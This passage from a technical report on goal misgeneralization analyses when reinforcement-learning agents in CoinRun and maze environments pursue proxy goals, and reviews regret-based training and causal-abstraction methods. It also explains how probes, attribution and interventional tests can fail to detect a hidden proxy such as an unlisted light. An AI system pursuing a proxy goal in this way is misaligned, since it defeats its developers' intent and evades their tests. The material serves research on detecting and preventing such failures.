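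Their third theorem concerns an agent that learns only that certain mechanisms will change, not how. No decision can then be ruled out in any context, and the lower bound on every preference gap is −1, whatever the training data contain. A node in a selection diagram gives the same kind of information, so a designer also needs the rest of the diagram, or data from the new environment, to predict the agent's choices.

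Such data can help a little. In a variation on the medical example, the system moves to older patients, and everyone knows that the share with Z = 1 rises from 40% to 90%. The lower bounds are then −0.55 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −1 for the reverse. These bounds are not tight, so the system may be more predictable than they imply.

### Adding an unknown goal

In goal misgeneralization, the observer doesn't know the agent's utility either. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical system that has learned its own notion of health, Y\*, and pursues this instead of the marker Y. They assume that whenever the marker indicates health, Y\* does so too with probability at least α:

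P_d(Y\* = 1 | Y = 1, Z = z) ≥ α

For the shift that sets Z to 1, the lower bound on the preference gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 becomes

α P_1(Z = 1, Y = 1) − 1

where P_1 gives the training probabilities under treatment 1. The bound for the reverse gap uses treatment 0. The table compares these bounds with the earlier ones. It also includes a case in which the system's beliefs may differ from the training data by a distance of up to 0.1, which Bellot and colleagues estimated by random sampling.

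| What the observer assumes | Treatment 1 over 0, at least | Treatment 0 over 1, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Utility known, beliefs match the training data | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Utility known, beliefs slightly inaccurate | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Proxy tied to the utility, α = 0.9 | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Proxy with no known tie | −1 | −1 |

Most of the change from −0.40 to −0.64 would remain even with α = 1, when the formula gives −0.60. This is because the assumption covers only patients whom the marker shows to be healthy. The system might also count some patients as healthy when the marker doesn't, which would make it rate treatment 0 more highly. An observer who could also limit that kind of error would get a tighter bound.

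Friedl and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the paper by Bellot and colleagues, describe this assumption differently. They say in a footnote that the bounds cover only proxies that are "statistically correlated with the actual utility under distributional shifts". Bellot and colleagues write that they do not need to know how Y and Y\* are related outside the training distribution, because the bounds already allow for that uncertainty.

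The formula supports their account. It uses the relationship between the two utilities only for patients who would have had Z = 1 without the second drug, and allows any relationship for the other 60%. This matters because a proxy that stayed correlated with the intended goal after the shift would do much less harm. The bounds cover proxies that stop being correlated with the intended goal, but give little information about them. If the coin had always been at the wall in training, the probability in the formula would be zero and the bound would be −1, whatever the value of α.

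### When distinguishing levels are rare

A developer can end the ambiguity by including some levels where the coin and wall are apart. If 2% of levels are like this, as in the original model, the wall-seeker is no longer optimal, so Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result no longer applies to these two goals. However, the wall-seeker's return is still within 0.02 of the best possible.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result for this situation. Here α and β are again the shares of distinguishing levels in training and at deployment, d is the loss that makes a level distinguishing, and all returns lie between 0 and 1. Suppose training stops at any policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, at least one such policy

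- is optimal for the proxy goal at deployment
- falls short of the best possible intended return at deployment by more than βd.

The proof builds a policy that always pursues the proxy. In distinguishing levels, the policy does this in a way that loses more than d, while in other levels pursuing the proxy loses nothing. The policy can lose at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its total loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance. At deployment, it loses more than d in a share β of levels.

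When 2% of levels are distinguishing levels, the theorem applies if training tolerates a shortfall of 0.02 or more. In our model, β is 0.50 and d can take any value below 1, so the guaranteed shortfall can be arbitrarily close to 0.50. The wall-seeker's shortfall is exactly 0.50.

Training until the return is closer to the best possible helps, but perhaps less than one would expect. The separated levels are 25 times as common at deployment as in training, so any loss on them is 25 times as large there. An agent that goes to the wall in only one of the two separated layouts loses 0.01 in training and 0.25 at deployment. To keep the deployment loss below 0.05, the training return would have to be within 0.002 of the best possible.

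Like the impossibility result, this theorem shows that misgeneralization is possible, not that it will happen. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the failure, but the corner maze needed a larger share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also found that training for much longer made agents slightly more robust in the maze with cheese on a dish.

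### Training on the levels with the most regret

Ordinary training gives each level a weight that depends on how often it occurs. The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose judges a policy by its worst levels. It uses the policy's regret in each level:

G^R(π; θ) = max_π′ V^R(π′; θ) − V^R(π; θ)

An imagined adversary chooses the distribution of levels, Λ, that gives the policy the highest expected regret. Training looks for the policy that keeps this regret as low as possible:

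min_π max_Λ G^R(π; Λ)

This is called minimax expected regret. The adversary can't find a level where the coin-seeker has any regret. For the wall-seeker, it can choose levels that all have the coin and wall apart, which gives a regret of 1. The memoriser's worst-case regret is also 1, so this objective excludes both failures but doesn't distinguish between them.

The second theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows that this works in general. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its return at deployment is within ε of the best possible, for any distribution over the available levels. When the policy can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. The policy's worst-case regret is therefore at most ε, and its regret at deployment can't exceed its worst-case regret.

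This guarantee does not depend on the share of distinguishing levels in training. A tolerance of 0.02 allowed a deployment return of 0.50 under ordinary training, but guarantees at least 0.98 under minimax regret. Conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best return under every distribution has a worst-case regret of at most ε.

The adversary should look for high regret rather than low returns. Suppose an impassable obstacle blocks the coin in some levels. Every policy earns 0 there, so an adversary looking for low returns would keep choosing these levels, and the agent would learn nothing from them. Their regret is also 0, since no policy could do better, so an adversary looking for high regret would ignore them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training against the lowest return can permit goal misgeneralization when some levels have a low maximum return.

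The guarantee weakens if the agent can't observe the whole level. The agent described earlier sees the wall clearly, but its blurred view of the coin is correct only 90% of the time. If the adversary places both objects but can't control the blur, the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0.10, and following the blurred view achieves it. This is also the best policy when the coin is on a random side. But if the coin stayed with the wall in 98% of deployment levels, following the wall would earn 0.98 and following the blurred view only 0.90. The policy that protects against a change in the rule for the coin would therefore earn 0.08 less when the rule doesn't change.

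### What happened in the mazes

Nobody can search all possible levels for the worst ones, so practical methods approximate the adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two of them on the corner maze, the maze with cheese on a dish, and Keys and Chests. Prioritized level replay samples levels from the training generator, estimates the agent's regret in each, stores those with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. ACCEL also makes small random changes to stored levels. In the main experiments, these changes could move a wall or the mouse's starting place but could not separate the cheese from the corner or the dish.

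Both methods need an estimate of regret. A practical estimator compares the agent's current average return in a level with the highest return it has achieved there. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also used an oracle that calculates the best possible return exactly. In the first two mazes, this only requires finding the shortest path to the cheese, but in Keys and Chests it requires considering 21,600 possible orders of collection for each level.

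Each agent was tested on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. In the corner maze, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to produce a robust agent, while every regret-based method did so at 1% and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. As the theory predicts, the regret-based methods usually trained agents on far more distinguishing levels than the generator supplied.

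The other combinations still failed when distinguishing levels were rare enough. Prioritized replay with the practical estimator was the least robust overall. Some failures were partial. In 122 versions of one corner maze that differed only in where the cheese was, agents trained with weaker methods found it in fewer positions.

The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimator did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels there have only three chests, so an agent rarely earns a high return by chance, and the estimator underestimates the highest possible return. In the coin-and-wall model, if the wall-seeker has never reached the coin in a particular level, its best and current returns there are both 0. The estimated regret is then 0, although the true regret is 1. The estimator can't distinguish an impossible level from one the agent always fails,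 and an agent that consistently pursues a proxy may fail many levels every time.

The thresholds shouldn't be applied to other systems, because the mazes are small and the researchers arranged one of them to make the failure clearer. In that maze, they gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, which encouraged it to rely on the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the approach could improve as AI systems become more capable, because a better adversary should be better at finding or creating rare levels with high regret, but this would also require better estimates of regret.

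### What the designer must supply

The theorem on minimax regret covers only the levels that the adversary can choose, so some of those levels must be distinguishing ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ACCEL could prevent misgeneralization even when the original generator never produced distinguishing levels, if ACCEL's random changes could introduce them. In the corner maze, this meant allowing ACCEL to move the cheese, which still required someone to decide that the cheese was a separate object that could be moved.

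If no such levels are available before deployment, the agent could ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Trinh and colleagues tested this in 1,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in random places, using an expert agent as the helper. All their methods did better than the agent did without help, but asking at random times worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain about its next action, and about as well as the best method that looked for unusual observations. Random requests probably helped because they often came before the agent had passed the coin. The two helper policies that learned on the test levels did much better, which shows that better timing was possible, but a designer who could train on those levels would not have this problem.

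The reward must also be correct in the levels that distinguish between goals, which is easy to arrange in CoinRun. But for the agent that judges code, the examples that distinguish between goals are exactly those that the engineer judges wrongly. On these examples, a correct answer gets no reward and repeating the engineer's mistake gets the full reward, so an honest agent has the highest possible regret as measured by the engineer's feedback. An adversary that seeks high regret would select these examples, and training on them would teach the agent to repeat the engineer's mistakes.

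## What if the proxy is not a variable in the graph?

So far, the coin-and-wall calculations have mostly represented each candidate proxy as its own node. A real agent may rely on a combination of several nodes, on one part of what a node describes, or on something missing from the graph. The table shows which conclusions from a selection diagram and an interventional test remain correct in each case. All calculations on the coin-and-wall model are the report's own.

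| The proxy is | Example | Selection diagram | Test that separates coin and wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| a node | the wall | predicts the return from the full layout | identifies the proxy |
| a function of several nodes | the side with more objects | predicts the return from the full layout | rules out the coin and the wall as goals |
| part of a node | the wall, within "end of the level" | predicts the return while the parts stay together | rules out the coin, but can't separate the parts |
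| missing from the graph | a light on one side | can give a wrong return with no sign of error | rules out the coin, but makes the agent look like a wall-seeker |

### Combinations and parts

An agent might go to the side with more objects and pick a side at random when the numbers are equal. It always finds the coin when the coin is beside the wall, and half the time when they are apart. Its return is therefore 0.99 in training and 0.75 at deployment. Its choices depend only on the wall, the coin and chance, so the selection diagram is still correct, and the transport formula gives 0.75 if it uses the positions of both objects.

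When the experimenter separates the coin from the wall, this agent ends at each of them half the time, like an agent that always picks a side at random. But if the experimenter added a rock beside one of them, this agent would choose the rock's side every time.

The value of a combined quantity is usually not enough to predict an outcome. When Jalaldoust and Bareinboim count the features present, a count of one is compatible with any expected label between the lowest and highest values that a single feature gives.

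A node can also be too coarse. The CoinRun graph has a node for the end of the level, which merges the wall with the rightward direction. The coarse graph was enough to predict that an agent following either one would miss coins. Finding out which one the agent followed required making the wall permeable, an intervention that the coarse graph can't represent.

### Variables that can be set in several ways

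Causal models normally assume that once we set a variable to a value, it doesn't matter how we did it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, argue that it often does matter. In their invented example, researchers measure total cholesterol without knowing that it consists of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
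|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

Setting total cholesterol to medium has no single effect. The probability of heart disease becomes 0.1 if the treatment makes HDL high and LDL low, and 0.8 if it makes HDL low and LDL high. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so the overall rate of heart disease is about 0.48. The same instruction could therefore help patients or harm them. Among people who already have medium total cholesterol, the rate is about 0.61, which differs from the result of either treatment.

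A randomised trial would not expose the problem, because it would measure only the effect of whichever drug or diet the researchers had chosen. The results would not show that another way of reaching the same total could have the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines think it would be better to report the whole range of effects, assign probabilities to the hidden components, or answer "can't tell".

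Two laboratories could run into the same problem with a CoinRun agent that has learned only to move right. Suppose one laboratory mirrors each level so that it ends on the left, while the other keeps the layout but removes the end wall. Both have intervened on "the end of the level", but the first would find that the agent no longer heads for the end, and the second would find that it still does.

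A coarse variable can be good enough for some questions. Spirtes and Scheines change their example so that heart disease depends only on total cholesterol. Medium cholesterol then gives a 0.3 probability of heart disease, however the doctor achieves it. They call such an effect determinate. But HDL also causes another disease, whose probability is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, so the effect of medium cholesterol on that disease is still ambiguous. Similarly, "end of the level" is good enough for predicting whether the CoinRun agent will miss a coin, but not for predicting where it will stop.

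Allowing for ambiguity also reduces what we can learn from data. In the original example, Spirtes and Scheines ask whether each of four measured variables affects each of the others, assuming very large samples. Six of these twelve questions have a definite answer if every intervention is unambiguous, but only two do if interventions may be ambiguous. For example, we can no longer conclude that changing total cholesterol has no effect on the disease caused by HDL, because that would be false for any treatment that works by changing HDL.

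### A light that nobody listed

In an extended version of the coin-and-wall model, a light shines on one side of the level, B. This is the wall's side in every training and test level. The designer leaves the light out of the graph. A light-seeker goes to the lit side and ignores everything else.

In training, the light-seeker behaves exactly like the wall-seeker and earns 0.98. When an experimenter puts the coin opposite the wall, the light stays with the wall, so

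P(Z = W | do(C ≠ W)) = 1

The wall-seeker gives the same result, and more runs of the test would not change it. At deployment, the light is on a random side, independently of the wall and the coin, so the same probability falls to 0.50.

The mistake in the selection diagram is easy to miss. A frozen policy needs no selection node at the action, because the network that turns images into actions stays the same. But that reasoning holds only if the graph includes everything in the image that the policy uses. In the designer's graph, the action's only parents are the wall and the coin, so the light's behaviour is hidden inside the mechanism for the action:

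training: B := W and A := B, so A := W

deployment: B := a random side and A := B, so A := a random side

The rule that produces A from W and C has changed, even though the network's weights have not. By leaving out a selection node at the action, the designer incorrectly claimed that this rule would stay the same.

One repair is to add the light to the graph, with arrows W → B → A and a selection node pointing to B. The transport formula then sums over eight layouts instead of four. The light and the wall never varied separately in training, so the agent's success in four of those layouts is unknown, and the designer gets a range instead of a single figure. In each row of the table, the light is on a random side at deployment.

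| Coin at deployment | Predicted return, light missing from the graph | Possible return, light in the graph | Light-seeker's actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| on a random side | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.50 |
| always beside the wall | 1.00 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 0.50 |
| always opposite the wall | 0 | 0 to 0.50 | 0.50 |

The prediction in the first row is right only because two errors cancel. The formula assumes that the agent always succeeds when the coin is beside the wall and always fails otherwise, but it succeeds half the time in both situations. The second row is more worrying because a designer who had concluded from the tests that the agent seeks walls might try to make it safe by always putting the coin beside the wall. The designer would expect a return of 1.00 and get 0.50.

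Leaving out the light also makes an agent with the wrong goal look as if it has lost its capability. An observer who records only the wall and the coin sees the agent reach each of them in half the deployment levels. Its regret is 0.50 for both goals, the same as the memoriser's, so it seems to have stopped pursuing anything. Once the observer adds "go to the light" to the list of possible goals, the agent's regret for that goal is zero everywhere, and it clearly has the wrong goal. A finding that an agent has lost its capability is therefore always provisional, because it shows only that the agent's behaviour fitted none of the goals on the list.

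### Relating models with different variables

Leaving variables out of a model is normal, and often harmless. Causal abstraction is the theory of when a coarse causal model correctly describes the same system as a detailed one. It uses a map, τ, from states of the detailed model to states of the coarse one, and a second map, ω, from interventions on the detailed model to interventions on the coarse one. The abstraction is exact if, for every permitted intervention ι,

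τ(P_detailed after ι) = P_coarse after ω(ι)

In other words, intervening and simplifying give the same result in either order. An abstraction is constructive if each coarse variable summarises a separate group of detailed variables.

The designer's graph is an exact abstraction of a more detailed model of the training environment that includes the light, if the light follows the wall under every permitted intervention. Moving the wall in the designer's graph then corresponds to moving both the wall and the light in the detailed model. The shift at deployment is an intervention on the light alone, which has no counterpart in the designer's graph. Listing the permitted interventions shows that the tests support only claims about those interventions, though it won't reveal the light.

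Could abstraction carry results from a training model to a deployment model with different variables? *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) connects transportability with causal abstraction, but it assumes that both environments have the same variables, graph and interventions, and that we know which mechanisms differ. Its setting has "no change of granularity", so it doesn't cover the missing light.

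They look for a single map that turns the old environment's results into the new environment's results under every intervention. This is more demanding than the usual question of whether we can compute one particular quantity in the new environment. If such a map exists, every causal quantity transports. When there are no hidden common causes, they build the map one variable at a time in causal order, checking at each step that the transformed mechanism matches the new one. When there are hidden common causes, they transform each group of variables linked by them as a unit. If a group's mechanism may change, they don't allow interventions on only part of that group.

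Individual quantities may be transportable even when no such map exists, which Felekis and colleagues call the compatibility gap. The original coin-and-wall model is an example. Suppose the permitted interventions include placing both the wall and the coin by hand. Those experiments give the same results in both environments, so the map has to leave every layout unchanged and can't turn the 98% rule for the coin into random placement. But we can still compute a frozen policy's return at deployment with an ordinary transport formula, once we know how often each layout occurs there.

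When there is no exact map, Felekis and colleagues look for the best approximate one. The user states how far each changeable mechanism might shift, and the method finds the map with the smallest worst-case error over those possibilities. It then uses that error to compute an interval that must contain the true answer if the shift is within the stated limits. This works even without data from the new environment, but only for linear models. It also assumes the model of the old environment is correct, so the interval does not account for errors in estimating that model.

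Their test on real data shows how much the results depend on the stated limits. They estimated the effect of tree cover on dissolved oxygen in a stream in Portland, using data from other streams. The method gives a wide general interval and a narrower one. The actual shift was about 1.17, and the narrow interval contained the true answer (the value implied by the fitted linear model) at all four levels of tree cover once the permitted shift was 2.0 or more. But when they used observational data from the stream to set the limit, it came out at 0.2, and the narrow interval missed the answer every time. A designer who has left out the light is in a worse position, because no limit on the rule for placing the coin allows for a change in the rule for the light.

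*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) relates models with different variables. In its example, one team has modelled hunting, deer, squirrels and berry bushes, while another has modelled wolves, eagles, red deer, fallow deer and squirrels. The paper maps both models into parts of a coarser model of humans, predators, deer and squirrels, adding red and fallow deer together as deer, and wolves and eagles together as predators. The maps must preserve the causal connections among the variables they keep.

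This makes it possible to combine data the teams recorded at different levels of detail. In a simulation with 2,000 samples from one model and 4,000 from the other, Schooltink and Zennaro estimated the joint distribution of deer and squirrels. The error, measured by a standard distance between distributions, was 0.34 with the first dataset, 0.77 with the second and 0.22 with both. They also estimated how predators and humans vary together, but because neither dataset contains both, they had to fill in the missing values.

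However, they take the maps as given and leave learning them to future work, so someone must already know that red deer and fallow deer are both deer. They also show that several coarse models can be consistent with the same detailed ones. Since all the models describe one system, the method doesn't address what happens when a mechanism changes. *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge* (2026) builds on a related framework in which causal knowledge can pass between local models, but again only if the models share an abstraction that agrees with each of them under intervention.

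The designer's variables may also differ from the agent's. Friedl and colleagues assume in their impossibility results that the agent's model of the world has the same variables as the true model. They set aside the case where it doesn't, which they call ontology mismatch, and ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerned a variable missing from the agent's model. If an agent could answer questions but its model represented only lit and unlit sides, it might have no correct answer to "Were you going to the wall?" The assumption makes the results easier to state, but they don't cover a proxy that the developers have no word for.

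### Looking for the missing variable

One approach is to learn the variables from data instead of asking a designer to list them. Schölkopf and colleagues call this causal representation learning, and describe it as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations, such as pixels. It could find a light that nobody had thought of, provided the light sometimes moves separately from the wall. If the two always occur together, a model with one variable called "lit wall" fits the images as well as a model with two, and more images of the same kind won't show which model is right. The method may also find the variables that best explain how levels are made, which need not be the ones the agent uses.

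An experimenter could also vary features that aren't in the graph, keeping the coin opposite the wall while randomising the lighting, textures, background objects and everything else the level editor can change. If the light is on a random side in each level, the probability that it is on the same side as the wall in ten consecutive levels is about 0.001, so the experimenter would almost certainly detect the light-seeker.

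Finding which feature the agent follows need not take many more levels. Suppose the editor can place 1,000 features on either side independently, and the agent always goes to the side of one of them. After ten levels, we would expect about one other feature to match all the agent's choices by chance, and after 20 levels, about 0.001. Even if the agent responds to whether two features are on the same side, there are only about half a million pairs, so 30 levels would usually be enough. Real agents make mistakes, so they would need more levels. It is harder to ensure that the thousand features include the one the agent follows.

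This method can fail because the editor has no setting for the relevant feature, or because the feature can't be moved separately. For example, the experimenter can only switch off a lamp built into the wall. A setting may also be ambiguous in Spirtes and Scheines's sense, since "change the lighting" could mean changing its brightness, colour or direction. If everything is randomised, the levels may look so strange that the agent stops working, so the experimenter needs to check that the agent can still reach things.

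The same randomisation is useful during training, even if nobody suspects the light. If the light were on a random side in every training level, a light-seeker would earn only 0.50, so ordinary training would strongly discourage light-seeking.

A third approach is to examine the network itself, for example by training a small classifier, called a probe, to read a quantity from the network's internal activations. A probe trained to find the wall in ordinary levels would work perfectly on a network that represents only the light, because the light is always on the wall's side. Finding the parts of the image that most affect the output has a similar weakness if the light falls on the wall, since the same pixels show both.

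Intervening on the activations is more informative but can also be ambiguous. Felekis and colleagues mention the study of neural networks as one use of causal abstraction. The activations form the detailed model, and a researcher's explanation of the network forms the coarse one. To test the explanation "this part represents the wall's side", we could copy that part's activations from a level with the wall on the right into a run with the wall on the left. If the agent then goes right, the explanation seems correct. But the light was also on the right in the level we copied from, so an agent that seeks the light would go right too. The test separates the two explanations only if we copy from a level where the wall and the light are on opposite sides, and we must have thought of the light to build such a level.

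Internal evidence can still show that a listed variable is absent. Trinh and colleagues' helper policies suggested that the coin was missing from a late layer of the CoinRun agent. A result like that would give a designer reason to look for another explanation of the agent's success.

Unexpected behaviour can also reveal that a variable is missing from the graph. Friedl and colleagues recount how astronomers inferred the existence and position of Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, before Johann Galle observed it in 1846. In training and testing, the light-seeker shows no such irregularities, because the wall predicts all its actions. At deployment it departs from the wall-seeker's behaviour half the time, so the chance of at least one departure in ten levels is about 99.9%. A designer who compares each action with the prediction from W and C could stop the agent after a few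 failures. Finding the cause would take longer, because the astronomers could use a theory of gravity to work out where to look, while the designer would know only that something in the image other than the wall or the coin had moved.
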